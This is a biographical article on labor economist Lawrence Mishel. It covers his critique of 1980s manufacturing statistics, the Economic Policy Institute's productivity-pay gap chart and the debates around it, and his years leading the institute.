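# Lawrence Mishel: labor economist and president of the Economic Policy Institute

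## Education, union work and the 1988 study of manufacturing statistics

Lawrence Mishel (born 1953) is an American labor economist who studies wages, unions and inequality in the United States. He joined the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, as research director in 1987 and was its president from 2002 to 2017. For decades he argued that public policy and employers' power over workers, rather than new technology, explained why most Americans' pay grew slowly.

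EPI was very new when Mishel arrived. Jeff Faux, its first president, had founded it in October 1986 with Barry Bluestone, Robert Kuttner, Ray Marshall, Robert Reich and Lester Thurow, to study how the economy treats low- and middle-income workers. Eight unions pledged money for the first five years. Mishel described the gap the founders meant to fill in an interview for The Intercept's *A Leftist Economist Steps Aside As the Debate Shifts His Way*. He said the Brookings Institution then represented the liberal position in Washington, against the American Enterprise Institute and the Heritage Foundation on the right, but was "hostile to industrial policy, not interested in workers and unions". Faux wanted research that would get into the news, and would ask Mishel what the headline was when he proposed a project.

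### Graduate school and union jobs

Mishel comes from Philadelphia. According to his Economic Policy Institute biography, he earned a bachelor's degree at Pennsylvania State University, a master's in economics at American University and a PhD in economics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The fullest account of his Wisconsin years is Mishel's part of *Personal reflections on the life and legacy of Bill Spriggs*, a tribute written with Wilson. His part begins in 1977, when he entered the doctoral program with William Spriggs, who later became chief economist of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions.

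The two shared an office and studied together for the comprehensive exams in theory and labor economics. They also joined study groups that students had organized on heterodox labor economics, meaning approaches outside the profession's mainstream. Mishel remembers these as the place to learn what the department was not teaching. In 1980 they went on strike with the TAA, the graduate assistants' union, and Spriggs was its co-president the following year. (Spriggs later worked at EPI twice, and helped Mishel plan its program on race in 2007.)

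Mishel says other students treated graduate school as a place to collect tools, like engineers, or to become copies of a particular professor. He and Spriggs "wanted to study the economy not economics", meaning that they were less interested in the puzzles of economic theory than in who gets what, and why. He said much the same at a memorial session for Spriggs in January 2026, as McKay (2026) reported in *Institute update*. Both remarks are recollections from late in life, but they fit what he did next fairly well. He went to work for unions, and his early research dealt with bargaining power and the quality of official data.

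Before 1987 Mishel was an economist for the Auto Workers, the Steelworkers, the public employees' union AFSCME, and the Industrial Union Department of the AFL-CIO. He also held a fellowship at the US Department of Labor and a faculty post at Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations.

### What makes a union strong

Mishel published his main early paper on unions in the *ILR Review*, the journal of Cornell's ILR School. Economists had long disagreed about whether unions win more in industries that a few large firms dominate. Such firms can raise prices without losing many customers, so they have more to share with their workers. But several studies in the 1960s did not find that union coverage brought workers larger gains in these industries, and few researchers had since tested more elaborate versions of the idea.

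In *The Structural Determinants of Union Bargaining Power*, Mishel (1986) used government surveys of what employers spent on compensation between 1968 and 1972. He pooled the unionized manufacturing establishments in those surveys and estimated wage equations, which relate pay to the features of a workplace. In the equations, he included measures of competition in the product market, of how bargaining was organized, and of whether one large union or several small ones represented the workers. Since every establishment in the sample had a union, he was comparing stronger unions with weaker ones.

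Union wage gains were largest where employers had discretion over their prices and where unions covered most of the industry, bargained centrally and were not split into rival organizations. However, central bargaining brought no advantage in competitive industries. A union that negotiates for a whole industry can stop employers from undercutting one another on wages, but that helps less if buyers can go elsewhere. Mishel and Paula Voos published a related study the same year on how unions affect industry profits.

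The data cover five years in one sector, before the import competition of the 1980s. Because they are cross-sectional, they cannot prove that changing the bargaining structure would change wages. Still, the paper treats pay as the result of institutions and market power as well as skill, a view Mishel kept.

### How real output came to look too high

His first major project at EPI was about a different kind of measurement. Mishel (1988), in *Manufacturing Numbers*, argued, as the book's subtitle has it, that inaccurate statistics were concealing American industrial decline. (The first edition of *The State of Working America*, EPI's data book on living standards, came out the same year.)

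According to official figures for the 1980s, manufacturing kept its share of the country's real output despite a large trade deficit, and its productivity, meaning inflation-adjusted output per hour worked, grew more than 3 percent a year. Factory employment still fell. Efficiency explained the lost jobs if output was holding up, but imports and weak competitiveness were more to blame if it was really slipping.

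These figures came from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that compiles the national accounts. Its series, called gross product originating, measured each industry's value added, which is the industry's output minus the materials and services it buys from others. A carmaker's value added, for example, excludes the steel and tires it buys. Otherwise, statisticians would count the steel twice, once at the mill and again in the car.

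To follow value added over time they must also take out inflation, and for this they use a deflator, a price index that converts current dollars into the dollars of a base year. Manufacturing needs two, because the prices of what factories sell and of what they buy can move apart. The method is called double deflation:

real value added = (output ÷ output price index) − (purchased inputs ÷ input price index)

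The result therefore depends on using the right price index for inputs. BEA used the prices of domestically produced goods, even for parts and materials that factories imported. Between 1980 and 1985, the dollar rose and imports became cheaper relative to American goods.

For example, a hypothetical factory sells goods worth $200 in the base year and buys parts worth $100, so its value added is $100. Later it makes the same goods from the same number of parts, but imports them for $90 while the domestic price stays the same. If statisticians adjust the $90 using the import price, which is 10 percent lower, they get $100 of real inputs and find that value added has not changed. Using the domestic price instead gives $90 of real inputs and $110 of value added, so the factory seems to have grown by 10 percent when it has only found a cheaper supplier.

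Mishel thought the aggregate data showed this. From 1982 to 1985, manufacturing's real gross output, which includes the value of purchased inputs, rose 14.8 percent, while its real value added, which excludes them, rose 24.5 percent. He expected value added to grow more slowly, because companies were buying more of their components abroad.

Mishel also argued that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) used service prices that ignored suppliers' productivity gains, which made service inputs look too small. He objected that BEA valued computers at 1982 prices, which gave them too much weight in later years as they got cheaper. He also objected to a 1985 revision in which BEA lowered its estimates of manufacturing output for earlier years, so that the industry figures would add up more closely to total output. BEA later put the reduction at $60 billion for 1972 and $25 billion for 1977. Lowering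 the earlier figures made later growth look faster. Mishel called these adjustments fudge factors and reversed half of them.

He published the resulting corrections in the magazine *Challenge* in early 1989. All figures are annual growth rates or changes to them, in percent.

| | 1973–79 | 1979–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Published growth of real value added | 1.94 | 2.04 |
| Import prices | +0.44 | −0.50 |
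| Computer weighting | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Service prices | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| BEA's adjustments | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| Corrected growth of real value added | 1.42 | 0.91 |
| Published productivity growth | 1.43 | 3.38 |
| Corrected productivity growth | 0.92 | 2.23 |

The corrected rates differ slightly from the results of simple subtraction because the corrections compound. For 1979–85, Mishel's corrections remove more than half of the reported growth in output. Productivity still grows faster than in the 1970s, but the recovery is much weaker. For 1985–87, when the dollar was falling, his corrections nearly cancel each other out, lowering growth only from 3.29 to 3.14 percent.

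The import correction for 1979–85 and the figure for services were both BEA's own estimates. The services figure is based on the assumption that service prices were overstated by one percent.

### The exchange with Robert Lawrence

Robert Z. Lawrence, a senior fellow at Brookings, had argued for years that fears of deindustrialization were exaggerated. In *Issues in Measurement and International Comparison of Output Growth in Manufacturing*, Lawrence (1991) set out to test Mishel's criticisms. The same volume included Mishel's reply and a comment by Barry Eichengreen, an economist at Berkeley.

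Lawrence began with how much the import problem could matter at all. A table of transactions between industries for 1983 implied that manufacturers had used $79 billion of imported manufactured inputs, out of $1,347 billion of inputs in total. Manufacturing value added was $708 billion. If the price index for those imports was 10 percent too high, the error in value added would be

(0.10 × 79) ÷ 708 = 0.011, or 1.1 percent.

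He put the fall in the relative price of imports between 1982 and 1985 at 19 percent, which gives an error of 2.1 percent over the three years. Allowing for the growth of imports by 1986 raised the error to 2.9 percent. The wrong deflator could therefore explain about 3 percentage points of the 10-point gap between value added and gross output.

Lawrence argued that the rest might be real, because Mishel's expectation about outsourcing did not have to hold. Gross output counts a part again each time it moves between plants. If General Motors makes a part in one plant, paints it in another and assembles it in a third, the part appears in the shipments data three times. If the company imports the part already painted, it appears once, as part of the car. Outsourcing can therefore shrink both gross output and value added, so the ratio between them could move either way. Eichengreen accepted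 this in theory but asked how much it mattered in practice, which nobody had measured.

Lawrence also looked for confirmation in the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production, which is compiled differently. It rose 21 percent between 1979 and 1987, while BEA's measure rose 20 percent. Spending data also showed that goods had held their share of the economy. By 1987 the fall in relative import prices had largely reversed, and so had the bias. BEA had said that import prices made little difference over 1972–85 as a whole.

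Mishel replied that Lawrence had picked the wrong years and had never added the errors together. The dispute was about growth since 1979, but Lawrence had tested whether one error explained one puzzle in 1982–85. Lawrence's own price tables support Mishel's point about the years. In those tables, most of the fall in relative import prices came before the end of 1982, outside the years Lawrence examined but well inside Mishel's. The two hardly disagreed on computers, for which Lawrence's correction for 1979–87 was 0.26 points a year and Mishel's was 0.3.

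Mishel then extended Lawrence's calculation to 1980–85 and estimated that output was overstated by 4.9 percent, more than a third of the growth BEA had reported since 1979. This estimate is less reliable because he used an import price series for industrial supplies that Lawrence had tabulated but thought unsuitable, since it left out components for machinery and cars.

Mishel was also unimpressed by the match with the Federal Reserve's index, because the totals agreed while the figures for individual industries differed widely. BEA estimated that nonelectrical machinery, the category that includes computers, grew by 75.5 percent in 1979–86, while the Federal Reserve estimated 18.4 percent. For printing, the estimates were 12.5 and 42.8 percent. Mishel wrote that, with gaps this large, the totals agreed by luck. Lawrence had found the gaps himself and could not explain them. He had checked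 whether they were related to an industry's use of imported inputs. The correlations, at a little under −0.4, were in the direction a deflator error would produce but were not statistically significant.

Mishel concluded from his corrected figures that manufacturing's share of output had fallen by 3 to 4 percentage points since 1973, mostly since 1979. He estimated that this drop had eliminated 3 to 4 million jobs and explained more than half of the decline in manufacturing's share of employment.

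Eichengreen wrote that the available statistics were "simply too fragile to firmly support either view" and that the exchange made a good case for spending more on statistics. But he disagreed with Mishel about computers. Mishel had calculated that manufacturing, excluding computers, fell from 20.4 to 18.0 percent of the economy between 1973 and 1987. Eichengreen saw this as the ordinary replacement of old industries by new ones, and said that someone in the early twentieth century could have made the same calculation by leaving out cars.

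### What the revised figures showed

In July 1988 BEA answered its critics in its journal, the *Survey of Current Business*, conceding that the criticisms deserved careful attention and estimating the size of several errors. It suspended the series in June 1989. In his reply, Mishel pointed out that BEA had released no new data by December 1990 and complained that Lawrence had not told readers of the suspension. The revised series appeared in January 1991, the same month as the book containing their exchange, so neither could use it there.

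In its biography of Mishel, the Economic Policy Institute states that his 1988 research led the Commerce Department to revise its measure of manufacturing output, and that the new measure helped document the long decline of American manufacturing. The Intercept repeated the claim about the revision and placed it under President Reagan. The July 1988 reply came during Reagan's term, but the suspension and the new figures came under George H. W. Bush.

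Mishel's work influenced the revision. The Bureau of Economic Analysis wrote that it had suspended the series in response to criticism of its accuracy, citing as examples Mishel's book and a 1989 book by Edward Denison, an economist who studied the sources of growth. It cited only Mishel on the adjustments to earlier years.

Mishel was not the only critic. Denison objected mainly to the price index for computers, which counts a faster machine as more output. He calculated that BEA's treatment of computers had raised productivity growth in manufacturing by about one percentage point a year between 1979 and 1986. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also criticized the series in a 1988 report. Michael Mohr, who ran the BEA branch that produced the estimates, discussed Mishel's study in *Recent and Planned Improvements in the Measurement and Deflation of Services Outputs* (1992). He described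 it as covering the whole range of the old methods, but listed it beside several others, including one he had co-written in 1986. Mishel can fairly be credited with helping to bring about the revision, though not with doing so alone.

BEA adopted much of what he had asked for. It added import prices and replaced about 30 service prices with about 100. It also updated the mix of inputs for each year from 1977 to 1985, instead of using the 1982 mix throughout as it had before. It defended in principle the practice of adjusting industry totals to force them closer together, but made no such adjustments. It kept its computer price index and left the question of base-year weights to a later revision.

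The revision lowered estimated growth in manufacturing output for 1979–85 from 2.0 to 1.5 percent a year, a little under half of the way to the 0.91 percent Mishel had predicted. Combining the new output figures with the hours worked in Mishel's table gives productivity growth of about 2.8 percent a year, roughly midway between the old 3.38 and his 2.23. For 1977–87 the revision was small, from 2.7 to 2.5 percent.

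The reasons for the downward revision differed somewhat from those Mishel had given. Import prices, the main point of dispute between him and Lawrence, lowered growth in 1979–85 by only 0.2 percentage points a year. That is less than half of BEA's 1988 estimate, which Mishel had adopted, and also less than Lawrence's calculation implied. The figure may be somewhat too low because BEA lacked many detailed import prices for the years before 1981 and sometimes had to use domestic ones. Better service prices made little difference because they also rose quickly. BEA attributed the entire downward revision for 1977–87 to nonelectrical machinery, where it had dropped an earlier adjustment and accounted for the growing quantity of inputs that computer makers bought.

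The revised series gave much less support to Mishel's larger claim, about industrial decline. He had said that manufacturing's share of output fell by 3 to 4 points, mostly after 1979. The revised constant-dollar figures show no such fall, with manufacturing at 22.3 percent of gross national product in 1979, 21.5 percent in 1985 and 22.0 percent in 1987. The series began in 1977, so it cannot be used to test what he said about the mid-1970s. Manufacturing's share did fall in current dollars, from 23.4 percent of output in 1977 to 19.4 percent in 1988, and BEA had not changed its methods for those figures.

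## The State of Working America and the gap between productivity and pay

*The State of Working America* became Mishel's longest-running project. From 1988, EPI published a new edition about every two years, with tables, charts and commentary on family incomes, wages, jobs, wealth and poverty. The printed volumes ran to more than 500 pages, according to Inequality.org's *A New ‘State of Working America’* (2011). The site joked, as a compliment, that EPI could sound like a broken record, since every edition showed working Americans struggling and wealthy ones thriving.

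Most of the numbers came from government surveys. The main source for wages was the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. Interviewers ask about pay when a household is about to rotate out of the sample. EPI worked from the individual answers, so it could track wages at different points on the pay scale. Average hourly earnings came from a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of employers, the cost of benefits from the national accounts, and household wealth from the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances.

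Mishel worked on all twelve printed editions of *The State of Working America*. He wrote the first, the 1988-89 edition, with Jacqueline Simon. By the 1998-99 edition, his co-authors were Jared Bernstein and John Schmitt.

| Edition | Mishel's co-authors |
|---|---|
| 1988–89 | Jacqueline Simon |
| 1990–91 | David Frankel |
| 1992–93, 1994–95 | Jared Bernstein |
| 1996–97, 1998–99, 2000–01 | Jared Bernstein, John Schmitt |
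| 2002–03 | Jared Bernstein, Heather Boushey |
| 2004–05, 2006–07 | Jared Bernstein, Sylvia Allegretto |
| 2008–09 | Jared Bernstein, Heidi Shierholz |
| 12th edition (2012) | Josh Bivens, Elise Gould, Heidi Shierholz |

In February 2011 EPI launched an interactive online edition. Readers could pick any two years between 1917 and 2008 and see how much of the growth in average income had gone to the richest tenth of Americans. That group received 25 percent of the growth in 1932–57 and 87 percent in 1973–2008. One more printed edition followed in 2012. EPI now publishes updated figures in its State of Working America Data Library, a website on workers' living standards.

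### Jared Bernstein and the 1994 chart

Bernstein co-wrote nine editions, more than anyone except Mishel. He had a doctorate in social welfare from Columbia University and was particularly interested in poverty and low-wage work, which complemented Mishel's background in unions and wages.

He was also deputy chief economist at the Labor Department in 1995–96 and chief economist to Vice President Joe Biden from 2009 to 2011. After a decade at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, another Washington think tank, he joined President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers in 2021 and chaired it from 2023 to January 2025. While he was a member, the council printed a version of EPI's best-known chart in its 2022 *Economic Report of the President*.

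Mishel and Bernstein drew the original chart in 1994 to compare growth in productivity with growth in the median hourly wage. More than twenty years later, Mishel told The Intercept that they had taken it to a briefing with Robert Rubin, then director of President Clinton's National Economic Council. By Mishel's account, Rubin explained that cutting the budget deficit would lower interest rates and raise productivity, and that wages would follow. They showed him on the chart that wages had not risen with productivity, and he said, "I didn't know that." This is Mishel's recollection alone, and he did not claim that the briefing changed any policy. Hillary Clinton used the chart prominently in her 2016 presidential campaign.

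### How EPI draws the two lines

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) has changed the chart's inputs several times, and most of the later dispute is about these choices. Bivens and Mishel (2015) explained each choice in EPI's *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker’s Pay*.

The early charts used productivity in the nonfarm business sector, which BLS publishes every quarter. Bivens and Mishel switched to the whole economy, including government and nonprofits, using a series that BLS supplies on request. They also subtracted depreciation, the output that only replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, because it is not available as income. Both changes make the gap smaller. Between 1973 and 2014, productivity grew about 1.77 percent a year in the nonfarm business sector, 1.52 percent in the whole economy, and 1.33 percent in the whole economy after depreciation.

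They measured pay for two groups. One was the median worker, who earns more than half of all workers and less than the other half, but these data start only in 1973. For the longer chart they used average pay for production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about 80 percent of private-sector employees and whose pay BLS has tracked since the 1940s. The two series grew by nearly the same amount after 1973. The Harvard economists Stansbury and Summers (2017) discussed a known weakness of the longer series in *Productivity and Pay*. Many service employers seem to leave out salaried staff who supervise nobody, and some of these staff earn middle incomes.

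Wage surveys exclude health insurance and pensions. To include them, Bivens and Mishel multiplied the wage by the economy-wide ratio of total compensation to wages. This assumes that typical workers get the same share of their pay in benefits as everyone else. Benefits rose only from 18.3 to 19.7 percent of compensation between 1979 and 2014, so they explain little of the gap after 1979.

Finally, each line has to be adjusted for inflation. Bivens and Mishel adjusted wages with a consumer price index, to measure what workers could buy, and health benefits with a medical price index. For output they used the price index for net domestic product, which includes machinery and other things that households do not buy and leaves out the imports they buy.

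On these measures, productivity rose 96.7 percent from 1948 to 1973, and the compensation of production and nonsupervisory workers rose 91.3 percent. From 1973 to 2014, productivity rose 72.2 percent, but compensation rose only 9.2 percent for these workers and 8.7 percent for the median worker. Nearly all of that growth in pay came between 1995 and 2002.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

Bivens and Mishel then asked where the missing growth had gone. Their method amounts to an identity, with productivity and median pay both adjusted for inflation by their own deflators:

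productivity ÷ median pay = (average pay ÷ median pay) × (1 ÷ labor's share) × (consumer prices ÷ output prices)

Labor's share is total compensation as a fraction of net output. The gap widens if average pay grows faster than median pay, if labor's share falls, or if consumer prices rise faster than output prices. The growth rates of the three terms add up to the growth of the gap. The table gives each term's contribution in percentage points a year.

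| | 1973–79 | 1979–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–14 | 1973–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of compensation | 0.48 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Fall in labor's share | −0.13 | 0.14 | −0.61 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Consumer versus output prices | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Total | 0.63 | 1.24 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.21 | 1.12 |

Over the whole period, inequality of compensation explains 58.9 percent of the gap, the price difference 29.6 percent and labor's share 11.5 percent. Labor's share rose in the late 1990s, but the gap kept growing, mainly because pay at the top grew quickly. After 2000, the shift of income from labor to capital became almost as important as inequality among workers. Bivens and Mishel thought their figure for labor's share was too low, partly because the accounts treat executives' stock options as labor compensation.

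An invented firm shows how much depends on the choice of measure. It has five workers, each paid $20 an hour, who together produce $150 of output an hour. Some years later they produce $270. Output prices have risen 20 percent, so productivity is up 50 percent. Total pay has risen from $100 to $180, and labor's share is still two-thirds. But four workers now earn $30 and the fifth earns $60. Consumer prices have risen 25 percent. Growth in real hourly pay is then, in percent:

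| | Adjusted with consumer prices | Adjusted with output prices |
|---|---|---|
| Median worker | 20 | 25 |
| Average of all five | 44 | 50 |

In this five-worker example, EPI's 2015 method compares a 50 percent rise in productivity, measured with output prices, to a 20 percent rise in the median worker's pay, measured with consumer prices. Using output prices for both narrows the gap from 30 points to 25. Replacing median pay with average pay, still at consumer prices, narrows it to 6. Making both changes eliminates the gap, although four of the five workers can still buy only 20 percent more with an hour's pay. Using consumer prices for both productivity and median pay gives increases of 44 percent and 20 percent.

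### Average pay and output prices

Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist who led the National Bureau of Economic Research, made both changes. In *Did wages reflect growth in productivity?*, Feldstein (2008) found that productivity in the nonfarm business sector doubled between 1970 and 2006, and that average compensation per hour grew at about the same rate when adjusted for inflation in the same way as output. Employers judge what a worker is worth by the price of what the firm sells, not by consumer prices. Feldstein also cited employees' share of national income, which requires no price index and was 66 percent in 1970 and 64 percent in 2006.

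In *The Link Between Wages and Productivity Is Strong*, Michael Strain (2019) of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) extended the case with calculations by Robert Lawrence, Mishel's opponent in the dispute over manufacturing statistics. Lawrence started from a chart comparing gross business output with the wages of production and nonsupervisory workers. Switching to net output for the whole economy and counting workers as full-time equivalents removed 20 percent of the 2013 gap between them. Counting benefits removed another 8.2 percent, adding managers and professionals and using a broader measure of earnings 30 percent, and using output prices 35 percent. The adjusted lines stay together until 2001 and diverge only modestly afterwards.

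Bivens and Mishel had already made most of the adjustments in the first two steps, so the remaining disagreement is about managers and prices. They answered that including managers in the average hides what the chart is meant to show. The wages of the top 1 percent of earners rose 167 percent between 1973 and 2013. EPI gave a similar answer to another critic in *Nothing misleading about this*, saying that the chart does not show average pay and is clearly labeled.

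They wrote that consumer and output prices had moved almost together for decades before 1979, so the later divergence is a change in the economy that needs explaining. If computers become cheaper for businesses but household goods do not, workers miss out on part of the gain. They also pointed out that using the same deflator for productivity and pay would still leave 70.4 percent of the gap.

The two sides disagree more in their conclusions than in their figures. In EPI's data, average compensation at output prices rose 63.3 percent from 1973 to 2014, while productivity rose 72.2 percent. Feldstein and Strain show that employers as a group kept paying out most of what productivity growth allowed, at least until about 2000. Their findings do not measure the middle worker's gains, and Strain agreed that the gains had not been equal. He also called EPI's case for using production and nonsupervisory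 workers reasonable.

He also objected to the consumer price index itself. The economist Bruce Sacerdote found that these workers' wages rose 24 percent between 1975 and 2015 when adjusted with the Federal Reserve's preferred index, for personal consumption expenditures. Bivens and Mishel had explained in 2015 that they did not use this index because it includes things households do not pay for directly, such as medical care bought by governments and employers. The index accounts better for shoppers who switch to cheaper goods, but that explains only about a third of the difference between the two indexes. Even with growth of 24 percent, typical pay would be well behind productivity.

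### Whether productivity still raises pay

Stansbury and Summers accepted that the gap was real and used EPI's data to study whether faster productivity growth would still raise typical pay. Pay can lag behind productivity even when productivity growth raises it, if something else holds pay down. They therefore compared changes in the two growth rates over time, controlling for unemployment.

Since 1973, each extra percentage point of productivity growth has been associated with 0.7 to 1 percentage point of extra growth in median compensation, and 0.4 to 0.7 points for production and nonsupervisory workers. The estimates for the median worker were all clearly above zero, and almost none were statistically different from one. If this is right, productivity growth still raises ordinary pay, and policies that speed it up should help most workers even if nothing is done about inequality.

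EPI replied on the day the paper came out, in *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings*. EPI had always said that productivity growth was necessary but not sufficient for pay growth. A coefficient describes the effect of productivity when other conditions stay the same, and they had changed. Average unemployment was about 1.8 percentage points higher in 1975–2014 than in 1950–73. When EPI added the level of unemployment to the regression, the underlying growth in pay, apart from productivity and unemployment, fell from 2.5 percent a year in the earlier period to about zero in the later one. The coefficient on productivity fell from 0.6 to 0.5, and to a statistically insignificant 0.3 when the boom of the late 1990s was excluded.

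This reply is effective against the idea that productivity growth is enough, but it is a weaker challenge to the link between productivity and pay, because EPI reran the numbers only for production and nonsupervisory workers, for whom the link was weakest. Two years earlier, Bivens and Mishel had described median pay as the better measure. In an article for The Hill, Bivens suggested that the real disagreement was about the future. Stansbury and Summers might see the years after 1979 as an episode that had ended, while EPI expected employers to keep finding ways to hold down wages.

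### Whether typical workers became more productive

Scott Winship, also of AEI, accepted that the median worker had fallen behind but disputed the reason. In *Understanding Trends in Worker Pay over the Past 50 years*, Winship (2024) criticized EPI for comparing one group's pay with the output of everyone, including the self-employed. Economy-wide output also includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which involves no employees. When he matched workers to output in the nonfarm business sector, productivity in 2022 was 4.1 times its 1948 level and average compensation was 3.9 times its 1948 level. Median compensation, however, rose 50 percent after 1973, while productivity rose 111 percent.

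Winship's main explanation is that the typical worker's own productivity grew more slowly than the average. Nobody measures this directly, so he relied on studies of firms. In one British study covering 1996 to 2016, productivity did not rise at the median worker's firm, but rose nearly 50 percent for workers at the 90th percentile. Wages spread out similarly. Other research found that when a firm becomes more productive, its best-paid employees get the largest raises.

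He also argued that 1973 is a misleading starting point. Between 1929 and 1948 median pay had grown 38 percent more than productivity, and in 1973 it was still 21 percent too high relative to productivity, so some of the slow pay growth afterwards was a correction. He calculated that removing the early excess shrinks the gap after 1973 by about 40 percent.

Bivens and Mishel had answered the first argument in 2015. About 40 percent of productivity growth after 1979 came from more and better equipment, which cashiers and construction workers received as well as doctors. Typical workers were also better educated. The share of low-wage workers with at least some college rose from 24.6 to 45.0 percent between 1979 and 2014. Pay grew slowly even for high earners. Annual earnings between the 90th and 95th percentiles rose 37.2 percent from 1979 to 2013, while productivity rose 61.9 percent. It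 is hard to believe that none of these workers had become more productive. Mishel was blunter with James Sherk of the Heritage Foundation, who had made a similar case. In *Connecting the dots on the divergence between pay and productivity*, he invited critics to tell workers directly that their stagnant pay was their own failure.

Dean Baker, a former EPI economist, defended the chart in June 2024 after a *New York Times* column raised some of the same objections. In *The Productivity-Pay Gap and Phony Debates*, he noted that productivity has grown more slowly in the whole economy than in the nonfarm business sector, so EPI's use of the whole economy makes the gap smaller. He also argued that how productive someone appears depends on legal rules, since a software company's revenue per worker would collapse without copyright. His claim that a common deflator "barely changes the story" is too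 strong, because prices accounted for almost 30 percent of the gap in EPI's own 2015 figures.

The evidence from firms is inconclusive because researchers usually measure a firm's productivity by its revenue, which rises with market power as well as with skill. EPI's evidence is also indirect, because more schooling does not guarantee more output. On the starting date, Winship attributed the high pay of mid-century partly to New Deal wage codes, strong unions and wartime controls. Mishel would agree that institutions like these raised typical pay, but he and Winship differ over whether the result was excessive or a standard worth keeping.

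### The gap in 2026

EPI has since changed its deflators and, as Winship acknowledged, now adjusts productivity as well as pay with consumer prices. This removes most of the price difference from the chart and answers part of the critics' case. For 1973–2014, the current series shows productivity up about 63 percent and the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers up about 17 percent, compared with 72 and 9 percent in the 2015 paper. For 1948–1973, it shows productivity up about 110 percent and pay up about 90 percent, so pay no longer quite keeps up with productivity in those years. Revisions to the data may account for some of these changes.

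EPI updated its online tracker, *The Productivity–Pay Gap*, on July 30, 2026. Between the last quarter of 1979 and the first quarter of 2026, productivity rose 93 percent and the hourly compensation of production and nonsupervisory workers rose 34 percent.

In *Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America's Affordability Crisis*, published that fall, Shierholz and Bivens (2026) used the gap to argue that the public's anger over affordability has more to do with incomes than with prices. They calculated that typical hourly pay would be 43 percent higher if it had kept up with productivity since 1979, or almost $23,000 more a year for a full-time worker on the median wage. The estimate assumes that productivity would have grown just as fast under different wage policies. They attributed almost 80 percent of the gap to inequality among earners and the rest to the shift of income from labor to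 capital. The 2015 split is nearly the same, 84 and 16 percent, once prices are left out.

The newest data give less support to the claim that average pay keeps up with productivity. Talking Points Memo reported in 2026, in *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, that BLS had put labor's share at 54.1 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. BLS calculates this share before subtracting depreciation, so rising depreciation explains some of the decline. But Winship's comparison of average pay and productivity ended in 2022 and Lawrence's in 2013, so neither covers the newest data.

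## Running the Economic Policy Institute, 2002 to 2017

Mishel spent his first fifteen years at EPI under Jeff Faux, as research director and then vice president, and became president in 2002. Sources disagree about when he stopped being research director. The Economic Policy Institute's *Lawrence Mishel to step down as EPI president*, a 2017 press release, gives 2002, while Fable's *Lawrence Mishel*, an author note on a book site, gives 1999. The earlier date seems more likely because Eileen Appelbaum was EPI's research director before she moved to Rutgers University in 2002, according to CEPR (2010), the think tank she joined after Rutgers.

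In April 2003 Mishel told a conference of business journalists to watch typical workers' wages and to check whether President Bush's tax cuts created the promised jobs. That month the White House forecast 5.5 million new jobs by the end of 2004, more than 340,000 a month. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) built a website, JobWatch, to compare the forecast with the official job count every month, and hiring kept falling short. By October 2004 the site had as many as 21,000 visitors a month, according to EPI's 2003–2005 annual report. JobWatch was a fair test of the forecast but a weaker test of the tax cuts, because it could not show how many jobs the economy would have added without them.

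### Budget and staff

EPI was small for its reputation. *Think Tanks in the United States* (Karlsson, 2004), a survey for a Swedish government agency, listed it among ten key institutes for people who follow economic growth. Two others on the list, Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute, had budgets of about $37 million and $24 million at the start of the decade.

EPI's annual revenue ranged from $4.8 million to $6.6 million in Mishel's last seven years, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *Economic Policy Institute*, whose extracted data begin with 2011. EPI spent $6.7 million in 2011 and $6.5 million in 2017. It ran a deficit in five of the seven years, and its net assets fell from $5.0 million to $3.2 million. Robert Kuttner, one of EPI's founders, wrote in The American Prospect that there were too few liberal billionaires and that liberal foundations were often timid or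 drawn to whatever was new. But EPI's revenue rose to $8.0 million in the first year after Mishel left, and to $12.4 million by 2020.

Mishel was one of five employees at the Economic Policy Institute when he arrived in 1987. By 2015 it had 40, according to a profile by Rob Kunzig excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) reported that unions supplied about 29 percent of its funding in 2005–09 and foundations about 53 percent. Its *Describing EPI* lists 27 percent from unions and 57 percent from foundations for 2010–14. By 2024, the union share had fallen to 12 percent.

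### State groups, race and the 2008 campaign

Mishel helped create the Economic Analysis and Research Network (EARN) in 1998, while Faux was still president. EARN links independent groups that study economic policy in their own states. By the mid-2000s it had 47 groups in 36 states, with about 300 staff and combined budgets of $25 million, several times EPI's own. It later grew to more than 60 groups.

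EPI did the data work that small state groups could not easily do themselves, and the groups published the results locally. In 2005 it supplied figures on minimum wage increases in 26 states. It also held a conference in St. Paul that year, where people who had won increases in their states advised those still trying. The network gave EPI something to work on when Congress was unfriendly, as it was for most of Mishel's presidency.

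EPI started its Program on Race, Ethnicity and the Economy in 2007 with Algernon Austin. William Spriggs, Mishel's friend from graduate school, gathered scholars at Howard University to advise them. He later urged Mishel to hire Valerie Wilson to lead the program, and Mishel called hiring her one of his better decisions.

The Agenda for Shared Prosperity, begun the same year, was meant to give candidates detailed proposals before the 2008 election. The best known was *Health Care for America* (2007), by the political scientist Jacob Hacker. It proposed that employers either insure their workers or pay into a new public plan that anyone without good coverage could join. The leading Democratic candidates adopted versions of this idea, which became known as the public option. The Economic Policy Institute credits the agenda with shaping the political debate before the election. That claim is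 reasonable for health care, but the agenda's influence was limited, since Congress left the public option out of the Affordable Care Act in 2010.

EPI came closer to changing a rule on overtime pay. In 2013 Ross Eisenbrey, its vice president, and Jared Bernstein proposed raising the salary threshold below which employees automatically qualify for overtime. Two years later the Labor Department proposed raising it from about $24,000 to $50,000, which would have covered about 5 million more workers. The final rule set the threshold at $47,476, but a federal judge in Texas blocked it in November 2016, days before it was due to take effect.

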